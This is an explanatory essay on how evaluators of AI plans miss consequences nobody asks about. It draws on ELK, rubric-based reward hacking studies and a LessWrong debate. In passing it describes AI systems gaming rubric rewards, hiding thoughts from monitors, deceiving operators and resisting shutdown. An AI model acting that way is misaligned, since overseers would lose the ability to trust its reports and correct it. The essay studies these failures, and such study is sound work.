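# The coverage problem: consequences no evaluator thinks to ask about

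## Judging an AI's work by asking questions about it

People who must approve an AI's plan or work usually decide by asking questions about it. They put some questions to the AI itself, while others take the form of software tests or marking criteria. Even when every answer is true, the answers cover only what somebody thought to ask. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want of them), imagines asking GPT-N, a later model in the GPT series, for a fusion generator simple enough to build in his garage. The design works as advertised, he shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But he never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. GPT-N would have told him so, but it didn't mention it because he didn't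 ask. With the plans everywhere, other people will eventually find out.

Nobody in the story lies, and no component fails. GPT-N is honest but not forthright. It answers every question truthfully, but it need not volunteer what the listener would want to know. Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on a human asking the right questions. He grants that a table saw also relies on careful users, but says this is mostly fine because anybody can see how a table saw might hurt them. The point of a powerful AI is to reason about things too complicated for people, where the dangers are least likely to be obvious. He would rather have the system's designers face the problem once than leave every user to face it at every use. The inventor also can't undo his mistake, because he can't take back a published design.

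One commenter objected that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries, as people learned how accidents happen and built tools to catch them, and thought humans could keep doing part of the work for a good while yet. Another read the story as one about misuse, in which a dangerous technology reaches too many people and the solution is tighter control over who can use the model. That seems right about how the harm would occur, but it doesn't address the inventor's decision to publish. He meant well, received no false answers before approving the plans, and would presumably have kept them to himself had he known the danger. An inventor working without AI could make the same mistake, but AI makes it more common for people to approve designs they could not have produced and do not fully understand.

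### When the work outgrows the evaluator

The evaluator is whoever decides whether to approve the work, with or without AI help. An evaluator who can read a whole plan has some chance of noticing things that nobody listed in advance. That chance shrinks as the work grows or becomes harder to follow.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect AI to produce more output than humans can oversee long before that output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also says its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervised, corrected and approved the work. They point out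 that a human can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding the result, and quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Public projects give some idea of the quantities. Epoch AI, a research group, went through 7,524 changes to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor turned out work that would have taken an experienced developer, without AI, more than 24 hours. (The time estimates come from three AI models rather than from developers.)

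Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has shifted slightly. Bodkin and colleagues recount that in 2016 Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. An evaluator can easily lack both the attention and the ability to judge a system's work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim of research on the problem as finding protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a leading lab using such a protocol in production. Evaluators mostly use simpler methods.

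### Tests, rubrics and direct questions

A check is any question, test or criterion whose answer the evaluator uses. In question-answering evaluation, the evaluator approves or rejects an AI's plan or work based on the answers to a set of checks.

Programmers usually check software with tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with what it should be. They can rely on these tests heavily. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another, much of it with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.) The existing tests were in a third language, so the same suite could be run on both the old program and the new. Sumner didn't expect the experiment to work, but after a few days a high share of the tests were passing and the new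 code closely matched the old, so he decided to merge it (quoted in Willison, 2026). The job took 11 days and changed more than a million lines. Sumner spent much of that time reading the agents' reports and correcting the process, but he couldn't have read all the code in 11 days, so he had to rely on the tests in place of much of the reading.

Code can pass a project's tests and still be rejected by the people who maintain the project. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects, and it grades each proposed solution by automatically running the relevant tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares those grades with maintainers' decisions (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a codebase). According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four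 maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected roughly half of the ones that passed, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the figure doesn't show what current models can do. A rejection also doesn't prove that a change would have done harm, but it does mean that the maintainers cared about something the tests didn't cover.

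Tests sometimes leave out what a change was meant to improve. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines coding agents' attempts to make slow software faster. Only one fix in nine included a performance test. In 17 of 28 fixes that maintainers had merged, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show whether the fix worked. In 9 of 30 merged fixes, the researchers measured either no significant gain in speed or a loss.

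Essays, medical advice and research reports rarely have a single correct output that a program could test for. Here evaluators tend to use a rubric, a written list of criteria against which they, or more often another model, grade a response. The idea comes from educational assessment, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, explain in their survey. In its most finely divided form each criterion is a yes-or-no matter. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, give the usual arithmetic. A model called the verifier marks each of the m criteria with v = 1 for a pass or v = 0 for a fail, and the response's score is the share that it passes:

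s = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m

Developers use this score to compare models and to train them, by rewarding responses that score well. A fault that touches none of the criteria changes none of the v's, so the score stays the same. Yang and colleagues show this with a question about the capital of France. The response correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The rubric, which a language model wrote, has a criterion for the capital but none for the continent, so the response gets full marks. A human reader with no rubric would surely have noticed the error. Chen and colleagues, drawing on earlier research into AI judges, suggest that a grader with a rubric might miss it because rubrics define what judges attend to and so "license them to ignore everything else".

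The remaining common method is to question a model directly, as Wentworth might have questioned GPT-N. This needs no test suite or list of criteria, and it suits plans that nobody has carried out yet. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an account for general readers, gives the example of asking an AI whether a proposed action will lead to murder, and retraining it if the answer is yes. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, researchers who want to know what information a model holds also mostly try some variation on asking it. But a model may have learned to produce something other than the truth. If someone asks what happens when you break a mirror, a language model that has learned to continue human text may reply that you get seven years of bad luck, because such texts tend to continue that way. The same model might well say no if asked whether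 the superstition is true. Training on answers that people have marked right or wrong removes errors of this sort, but the model may still have learned to give answers that people believe rather than answers that are true.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned that worry into a research problem. They imagine the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with sensors and moving parts too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People rate some of these forecast videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose forecast video the model would rate highly.

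Many of the action sequences are too intricate for a person to follow. Some protect the diamond, while others only make the camera show a safe diamond. In Astral Codex Ten's version, for instance, a thief tapes a photograph over the lens. People give both videos the same rating. But the predictor must represent the difference in some form, because otherwise it could not forecast what the camera will show once the picture no longer depends on the diamond. This is the latent knowledge of the title, and the aim of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is to get the model to report it. The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough planner might get around those too, and Christiano and colleagues would rather not rely on securing the vault against its own AI.

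Their starting proposal is to attach a reporter, a further output that draws on the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can mark its answers only where they are sure what happened, so the plan is to train it on easy cases and hope that its honesty carries over to hard ones. But two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. They agree wherever people can tell what happened, which covers all the training cases, but give different answers once the tampering is good enough to fool an observer. If the people marking the answers make mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

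One natural fix is to favour the simpler of the two reporters, because looking up where the diamond is should be less complex than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues counter with a predictor that tracks individual atoms. Translating from atoms to "the diamond" might then be more complicated than simulating the observer, in which case a preference for simplicity would select the wrong reporter. They consider a series of such fixes and find a counterexample to each. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, later offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for better strategies, and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight people after evaluating 30 proposals.

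### Whether the answer is true, and whether anyone asked

In the vault example, the evaluator knows what to ask, and ELK is the problem of getting a true answer. Coverage concerns whether anyone asks the question at all. It is roughly how much the checks actually made reveal of what would change the evaluator's verdict. A complete solution to ELK would not change the outcome of Wentworth's fusion generator story, because GPT-N would already have answered truthfully if asked about the bomb. The bomb is an unasked consequence, an effect that would have changed the verdict but that no check revealed.

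Christiano and colleagues aim for "narrow elicitation", meaning unambiguous answers to questions that already make sense to the person asking. They accept that important things may happen which "the human has no way to ask about". If tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when Alice asks him for a random number, a reporter that attributes his choice to chance still meets their standard. They think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough for safety, since an AI that reliably keeps people safe gives them time to grow wiser and take up the harder questions later. They may be right, but someone still has to ask whether people will be safe, and ask it about the right plan. Wentworth's inventor already had the concepts he needed to ask about the bomb, but the question didn't come up.

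People who build rubrics already measure a verifier's accuracy separately from the quality of the rubric. *Rubricon* (2026), for example, tests accuracy by comparing verifier models with human experts on more than 3,400 pairs of a response and a criterion. Its best verifier, GPT-5 mini, was also consistent, with verdicts that agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. But even a flawless verifier would give full marks to an answer that puts Paris in Asia if no criterion checks where Paris is.

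Evaluators can use AI systems to help them think of questions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim while a human judges the arguments rather than the underlying task. A critic is a model used to point out flaws in another model's work, including flaws the evaluator may not have thought to look for.

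## What coverage means, and what optimisation does to unchecked properties

Suppose GPT-N could offer two generator designs. Both are cheap, work as advertised and fit in a garage, but only one is easy to turn into a bomb. Wentworth's inventor asks about cost, output and size, and gets the same true answers for both. He has no grounds for treating them differently, so he must approve both or reject both, and he will be wrong about one of them.

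Let x be a plan, and let V(x) be the verdict the evaluator would reach if they knew all of its consequences. In practice, the evaluator has a set of checks, Q, and sees only the true answer q(x) to each check q. Two plans x and y are *indistinguishable* under Q if q(x) = q(y) for every q in Q. An evaluator who goes by the answers has to give x and y the same verdict, so if V(x) and V(y) differ, the evaluator is wrong about at least one of the plans. Better judgement doesn't help, because the evaluator sees the same answers for both.

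Q has full coverage of a set of plans if no two indistinguishable plans in the set deserve different verdicts. Otherwise, coverage is a matter of degree. For a single plan, let W be the set of consequences that would change the verdict if known, and let R be the part of W that the answers reveal. Coverage is the share |R| / |W|, and anything in W but outside R is an unasked consequence. This measure is crude because it gives a minor defect the same weight as a bomb. A plan with 90% coverage can still be a disaster because of the remaining 10%. The evaluator also can't calculate coverage from the answers, which reveal R but not the rest of W, though statistical methods can sometimes estimate what is missing.

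Full coverage depends on which plans might turn up. The inventor's three questions would have been enough if nobody could make a bomb from any generator simple enough to build in a garage. Likewise, a test suite that catches every mistake human programmers tend to make may still have a gap that doesn't matter until something other than a human writes the code.

*RubricCraft* (2026) turns indistinguishability into a practical test. It counts a rubric as incomplete if attempts at a task "differ materially on some axis that no criterion addresses", and looks for such differences by comparing the attempts with one another. Because this method can only find differences among the attempts at hand, it would not reveal a danger they all share, such as every design having the potential to become a bomb.

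### True answers, honest answers and more answers

The definition assumes that every answer is true, but in practice answers can be false even when coverage is good. In an experiment in *MetaRubric* (2026), a small model marked another model's medical answers against rubrics, and the marks served as the reward in training. The reward rose, but when three stronger models marked the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions, they found that it satisfied less of the rubrics than before. The small model had given credit for information that the answers didn't contain. More criteria would not have helped, because the existing ones already required that information.

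Honesty is also different, because it concerns whether the answerer reports what it believes. An answerer can be honest but mistaken, or dishonest even if it happens to tell the truth about everything it is asked.

Adding checks can separate plans that were indistinguishable before, but only if the new checks test something the existing ones don't. A set of n yes-or-no checks sorts plans into at most 2ⁿ groups. Ten checks can therefore produce up to 1,024 groups, but only two if all ten are rewordings of the same question.

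*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of checks matters. The researchers took 105 health questions from HealthBench, which includes rubrics by medical experts, and had three AI models write their own rubrics for them. Another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, answered the questions and then edited its answers as little as possible to pass every criterion in a model-written rubric. The researchers counted the expert criteria that the edited answers newly passed and subtracted those they newly failed. Rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B produced no improvement, and rubrics from Opus-5 produced a small one. Edits that made answers fail the model-written criteria did lower the expert scores substantially. The generated rubrics were therefore of some use for detecting that an answer had got worse, but poor guides to improving one.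 The instruction to change little probably explains part of this, because a light edit is unlikely to meet an expert criterion by accident.

Gaps are also hard to spot by inspecting the checks themselves. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) reports the effect of deleting an average of about seven criteria from each rubric. The remaining criteria still looked sound individually, and only the list's overall make-up had changed.

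An evaluator can lose information even after asking the right questions. If a response passes eight criteria out of ten, its total is the same whichever two it fails. This fault is in how the evaluator combines the answers, but it can produce much the same symptoms as a missing check.

### What happens to whatever nobody checks

A gap in the checks may do little harm if whatever produces the plans ignores the checks. The gap is more likely to do harm when an AI searches for the plan that does best on them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to the properties that such a search ignores.

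In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can name only J of them, with J < L. The person's utility U increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so the state of the world s must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. A robot receives a *proxy*, a stand-in for the person's utility that increases with each of the J named attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. The robot changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as possible.

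Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unnamed attribute ends up at its minimum. If an unnamed attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a named one. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

A small example shows how much value can be lost. Let the true value of a plan be √a + √b + √c, where a, b and c are shares of a budget of 9. Because of the square roots, each extra unit given to a, b or c adds less value than the one before. An equal split is best and gives 3√3, or about 5.20. Now suppose the evaluator checks only a and b, so the checked score is √a + √b.

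| a | b | c | Checked score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.74 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The checked score rises at every step while the true value falls, even though every answer along the way is correct. Most of the loss comes late: 0.20 from taking the first two units from c, and 0.76 from taking the last one. Mild optimisation of incomplete checks may therefore look harmless for some time.

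Optimising the checks can still be better than doing nothing. If the whole budget had started out in c, the true value would have been 3.00, and the same search would have raised it to 4.24. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make this point about their first theorem too, and their main result is a second one about when the losses have no limit. Pick any level of utility u, however low. Optimising any fixed incomplete proxy will eventually drive utility down to u or below, on two conditions:

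- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one unnamed attribute has a low enough floor.

The compactness condition is also necessary, in the sense that without it the guarantee fails for some proxy. The condition holds, for example, if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, increasing any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

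The loss in the worked example is limited because c cannot fall below zero. Suppose instead that c can go negative and that shortages do more and more harm as they deepen, with each √x replaced by −e⁻ˣ. When a, b and c are all 3, the true value is −0.15. At 6, 6 and −3 it is about −20, and at 9.5, 9.5 and −10 it is about −22,000, though the checked score has improved by only a tenth of a point from the first allocation to the last. If the true value were a + b + c, moving resources out of c would not change the true value, and compactness would fail.

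This model may not fully describe an evaluator asking questions about a plan. Its attributes all compete for the same resources, but a search gains nothing by reducing an unchecked property that takes no resources to preserve. It isn't obvious, for example, that making a generator cheaper also makes it easier to turn into a bomb, though making it simpler might. Many checks are also pass-or-fail, while the robot's proxy can always go higher. If the evaluator asked only whether a and b were at least 3, a planner would gain nothing by raising either above 3 or by leaving any of the budget for c. With a and b at exactly 3, the true value could be anywhere from 3.46 to 5.20, and the evaluator would get the same answers.

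The model also assumes that the robot cares about nothing except the proxy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, relax this. They build on the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort away from those that are hard to measure. Wang and Huang's agent divides a limited amount of effort among N dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers K. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the evaluation, as opposed to the true objective, drives its behaviour. If a dimension has true weight w and weight r in the evaluation, the agent acts as if its weight were:

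- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)w if it does not

The uncovered dimensions lose the most relative to their true weights, so they get less effort than they should. With λ at one half and all the weights at 1, the agent in the worked example would choose 4, 4 and 1, for a true value of 5.00. That recovers most of what the single-minded robot lost. The checks on an AI that has partly absorbed what people want may not need to be nearly as complete.

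Wang and Huang also argue that coverage shrinks as AI agents get more tools, because each tool can go wrong by itself or in combination with others. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. One check per tool would then cover 18% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 2% with 100. They prove that K/N falls towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. But they assume that each dimension needs its own check at some minimum cost. A single test of the finished product can catch faults in many combinations, and some combinations matter far more than others, so the ratio may exaggerate how much evaluators will miss.

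Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to a proxy that never changes, and they show that revising the proxy regularly can help. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, the person can guarantee some improvement by always naming the J attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. But this requires the person to compare all L attributes, including any they haven't thought of.

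### Whether a fixed list could ever be enough

One might hope to escape all this with a sufficiently good list of checks. Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove that no fixed, finite list is good for every purpose. Take any criteria c₁, …, cₙ, each of which assigns a number to every pair of a query and a response. There is then some true reward R that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of them:

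Corr(R, α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ + β) = 0 for every choice of weights α₁, …, αₙ and constant β

For that reward, the best such prediction is no better than always guessing the average. The proof treats criteria and rewards as directions in a space where "perpendicular" means "uncorrelated". The space has infinitely many dimensions and n criteria account for at most n of them, so at least one direction is perpendicular to all the criteria. R can be any reward in that direction.

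This is a worst case in a strong sense, because the reward is chosen after the criteria are fixed, specifically to defeat them. Similarly, for any set of exam questions there is a syllabus they don't touch, but teachers normally know the syllabus before they write the exam. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of rubrics, say that as tasks diversify, the probability of a fixed rubric matching the true reward "approaches zero regardless of how carefully it is designed". The proof doesn't support that claim, because it contains no probabilities. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) assumes, more hopefully, that the true reward is a function of underlying criteria that somebody could in principle identify. If there are finitely many of them, a complete list exists for that task, and the difficulty is finding it.

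The theorem is also limited to weighted sums of answers. Questions can fully cover a property even when no weighted sum of their answers correlates with it. Suppose a plant is safe when exactly one of its two valves is open, and all four combinations of open and closed are equally likely. Neither "is valve A open?" nor "is valve B open?" correlates with safety, and no weighted sum of the answers does. But anyone who reads both answers can always tell whether the plant is safe.

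Gupta and colleagues use the result to argue for writing new criteria for each query. That may well be a good idea, but the theorem supports it less than they suggest. With any fixed procedure for writing criteria and adding up the marks, the final score is a fixed function of the query and the response, so the same construction yields a reward uncorrelated with it. Their experiments don't show fixed criteria failing badly either. On a test of agreement with human preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, GPT-4o scored 93.3% with fresh criteria for each query and 88.5% with a standard prompt that listed the same general qualities every time. On another benchmark, GPT-4 scored 63.3% both ways.

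Some fixed rubrics do much worse. Chen and colleagues cite a study of legal work in which the rank correlation between rubric scores and the true order of quality was 0.150, against 0.908 when judges compared pieces of work in pairs. The low correlation could come from missing criteria, inaccurate marking or a poor way of adding up the marks, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

### Models trained on rubrics

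In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate inaccurate marking from missing criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and a verifier model marked the responses during training. For each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked responses against the same rubrics, so any difference between the panel's marks and the verifier's had to come from the marking.

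This difference was large with the weak verifier. The researchers counted how often all three panel members rejected credit that the model had just started to get on a criterion. In medicine the share rose from 39% to 65% over training, and in science from 63% to 75%. With the stronger verifier it showed no upward trend, staying at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a separate experiment on hard HealthBench questions. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score for the same responses peaked at 31.2% and then fell. These are failures of accuracy, and a better verifier reduces them.

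Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether good marking was enough. They compared responses from the medical model trained with the stronger verifier with those from the base model, the same model before this training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it judged without them. Neither method gave a tie on 432 of the 500 prompts. On 304 of those, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubrics and the base model without them, while the reverse happened on eight.

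The judges without rubrics also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. The researchers had a model classify 12,956 criteria. By weight, 90.2% required a response to contain something, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% required it to be correct or to avoid something. Over training, responses went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, and from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. They also nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can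 mislead, so even carefully written rubrics may tend to have gaps of this kind.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is correlational. For a given prompt, responses that satisfied more of the "contain something" criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false hardly varied with these criteria, so the trained model may have made more false claims simply because it made more claims. The researchers did not change the rubrics to see whether the decline would go away, and they ran each configuration only once.

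The "rubric-free" judges also had some criteria. Their instructions named the qualities in the table and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard seems reasonable, but it favours the base model, and a human doctor might have weighed length against accuracy differently. The result was also weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics the model had not trained on and which give more weight to errors and missing cautions. The overall rating on HealthBench fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and the two methods of judging agreed on 58.5% of prompts without ties, compared with 27.8% in the main experiment.

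*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a rival explanation, blaming the way marks are added up. It found the same reversal in another small model, Qwen3-4B. Training raised the model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which tested whether it had made the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When every criterion earns separate credit, a model can make up for a missed emergency referral with easy advice about staying hydrated. When the researchers grouped the criteria without rewording them, and gave credit only if a response satisfied a whole group, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 34.9. Having a judge read the whole list and give a single mark brought it to 36.7. Making the responses 42% shorter barely helped.

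This is stronger evidence about cause than Mahmoud and colleagues had, because the researchers changed one thing and kept the criteria fixed. That change accounts for between a third and two-fifths of the loss in medicine, and for less in science. Some of the rest may well come from missing criteria. In a further experiment, the researchers added an unjustified high-risk medical test to the untrained model's answers, and the ordinary rubric reward rose by 0.3 points because no criterion forbade the test. When they grouped the criteria, the reward fell by 1.4 points instead. It fell by 5.8 points when they also rewrote each group and added a sentence naming something that would make the response fail.

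## The argument that honest answers are not enough

The researchers in these experiments could compare rubrics with something better, such as physicians' criteria or a panel of stronger models, but an evaluator whose AI knows more than any available expert has no better standard to use. *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that such an evaluator will miss important consequences even if the AI hides nothing. Most of the argument about questions comes from the post's much longer comment thread, where other AI safety researchers tried to refute Wentworth.

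He begins with the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people were building things nearby and probably weren't thinking about it much. He guesses that more than 99% of the extinctions humans cause are side effects. An AI might similarly release a great deal of waste heat, or remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it causes rust and fires, and people would die as a result. Someone reading all the AI's thoughts would find none about killing people. To raise the alarm, they would have to predict the consequences of a very complicated plan themselves.

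Wentworth is arguing against the common hope that even an AI with an incomprehensible plan would have to think, at least once, that deceiving its operators would be useful, and that whoever was monitoring its thoughts would notice. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, say they have heard this from many people in the industry, including a handful of lab leaders. They reply that people can't yet read those thoughts well, and that training an AI until the monitor stops detecting such thoughts may only teach it to hide them. Wentworth's objection would apply even if people could read the thoughts perfectly.

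In the most prominent reply, Buck Shlegeris asked what would happen if people asked the AI whether it was going to disempower them, or whether they would be happy with the results of its plan, every five minutes if necessary. He thought many misaligned AIs could easily answer such questions correctly well before they were powerful enough to kill everyone by accident, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate. If the AI admitted it was dangerous, labs and governments would be far more willing to slow down.

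Wentworth didn't set out his answer in numbered steps, but it amounts to three premises:

1. The evaluator's approval depends on a plan only through the answers to the checks.
2. When the planner knows much more than the evaluator, some plans have consequences that would change the verdict but that no check reveals.
3. Asking the planner what to ask doesn't solve this, because judging its reply takes the knowledge that the evaluator lacks.

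The evaluator will therefore approve some plans they would have rejected had they known more, even if every answer is true. The premises don't establish how many such plans there will be or how much harm they will do. The chaff flower is only an analogy, meant to suggest that there could be many and that the harm could be total.

### Three ways that asking can fail

Ramana Kumar, another commenter, found it hard to tell which of Wentworth's arguments would still apply if people made a serious effort at safety. Wentworth responded by separating three failures:

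- Nobody asks whether people will be happy with the outcome. He puts this down mainly to organisations, which he considers dysfunctional by default once they have more than ten members.
- Somebody asks, but the reply isn't a report of what the model knows. Nobody knows how to train a model to turn a question into a search of its own knowledge and put the result back into words.
- People don't know which questions they need to ask, or how to get the AI to tell them.

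Only the last of these, not knowing what to ask, is the coverage problem, and it affects even diligent evaluators who get true answers. A consequence also goes unrevealed if nobody asks an obvious question, but a rule that somebody must ask would fix that, and Shlegeris and Kumar both expected people to ask anyway.

Getting a model to report what it knows is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Wentworth illustrates it with someone who types "will we be happy with the outcomes?" into GPT-3. The model predicts what text is likely to follow. A colleague with tools for inspecting the model confirms that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and their boss concludes that the answer must be trustworthy. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with the plan. When Kumar pointed out that research on eliciting latent knowledge aims to fix this, Wentworth agreed, and said he expected people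 to use a solution if it was reliable and didn't reduce performance too much.

### What the AI knows about the harm

Honest answers can only pass on what the answerer knows or can find out. Leo Gao, another commenter, distinguished three cases, using human extinction as the harm:

- The AI intends the harm, perhaps because it would prevent its own shutdown, and tries to get around oversight.
- The AI foresees the harm as a side effect but doesn't care.
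- The AI doesn't foresee the harm.

Honest answers would expose intended harm, but an AI that intends harm has every reason to lie, so the difficulty is getting honest answers. Gao regards harm that the AI foresees and ignores as equivalent to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because solving that problem would let people find out whether the AI expects its plan to kill everyone. He assumes they would ask, which seems reasonable for extinction but less so for a consequence as specific as a generator that doubles as a bomb. Coverage matters most for foreseen side effects, since an honest AI would reveal them to anyone who asked.

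Gao argues that if the AI knows people will shut it down once they learn what its plan would do, it has an incentive to undermine their ability to shut it down, or to find plans whose harmful effects even it can't see. Asking better questions could therefore turn ignored harm into intended or unforeseen harm.

Gao points out that getting an AI to report what it knows doesn't help with harm it hasn't foreseen. Some of this harm would occur however hard the AI tried to prevent it, and he considers that mostly outside the subject of alignment. In other cases, which he thinks include the chaff flower, the AI could have worked out the consequence but was negligent. Honest answers might help with negligence more than he allows. If asked whether a plan will use up the oxygen, a capable AI may well work it out for the first time in order to answer, but an evaluator still has to think of that question.

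### Whether evaluators have only the answers

In practice, evaluators can also read a plan, try out part of it, or reject it because they don't understand it. If we count each of these as a check because it tells the evaluator something about the plan, the premise becomes true by definition. The premise is more convincing when a plan is too long or difficult to read and most of its effects come after approval. Trials can also miss consequences, as when Wentworth's inventor built a working generator and learned nothing about bombs from it.

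A forthright AI would be a bigger exception. A commenter on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* proposed a system that helps only when it believes the user wants something and understands the implications in enough detail. It would have kept talking to the inventor until he understood and approved of the consequences for society. But any design has countless implications, and the inventor would be relying on the system to judge which few matter to people.

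### Whether the planner can say what to ask

Wentworth thinks that having the AI suggest the questions wouldn't solve the problem, even if it knows much more than the evaluator. The evaluator would still have to judge whether the suggested questions are the right ones, which takes the knowledge they were hoping to get from the AI. They could ask the AI about its suggestions, but then they would have to judge that answer too. Elsewhere, Wentworth likens asking an AI what to ask to asking it what to do, because both depend on the AI already having a good idea of what people want.

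This argument skips a step if we assume that every answer is true. Suppose the AI knows that the generator could become a bomb, and also knows that the inventor would care. If he asks "Which facts would change my mind about this design?", then by assumption he gets the correct answer, and he doesn't need to judge whether it is right. For the premise to hold, either the AI must not know what would change his mind, or the wording of his question must fail to capture what he wants to know. Wentworth argues that wording can fail this way. An action might have effects that people would never notice but would be unhappy about if they did, and a question about whether they will be happy doesn't clearly cover those effects.

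A commenter called William_S also questioned the premise. He asked why an AI that can't tell us whether we'll be happy with a plan should be able to design a fusion generator that works, rather than one that merely looks right to us. Kumar replied that developers can score a generator with simulations and test runs, and that an AI gets its abilities from training on such scores. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether people will be happy with a plan.

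William_S then suggested a measure that people do have. They could ask the AI to criticise the plan, and give it a reward of 1 if the criticism makes them think they would be unhappy with the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The inventor would then not have to think of bombs himself, only recognise that they mattered once the AI brought them up.

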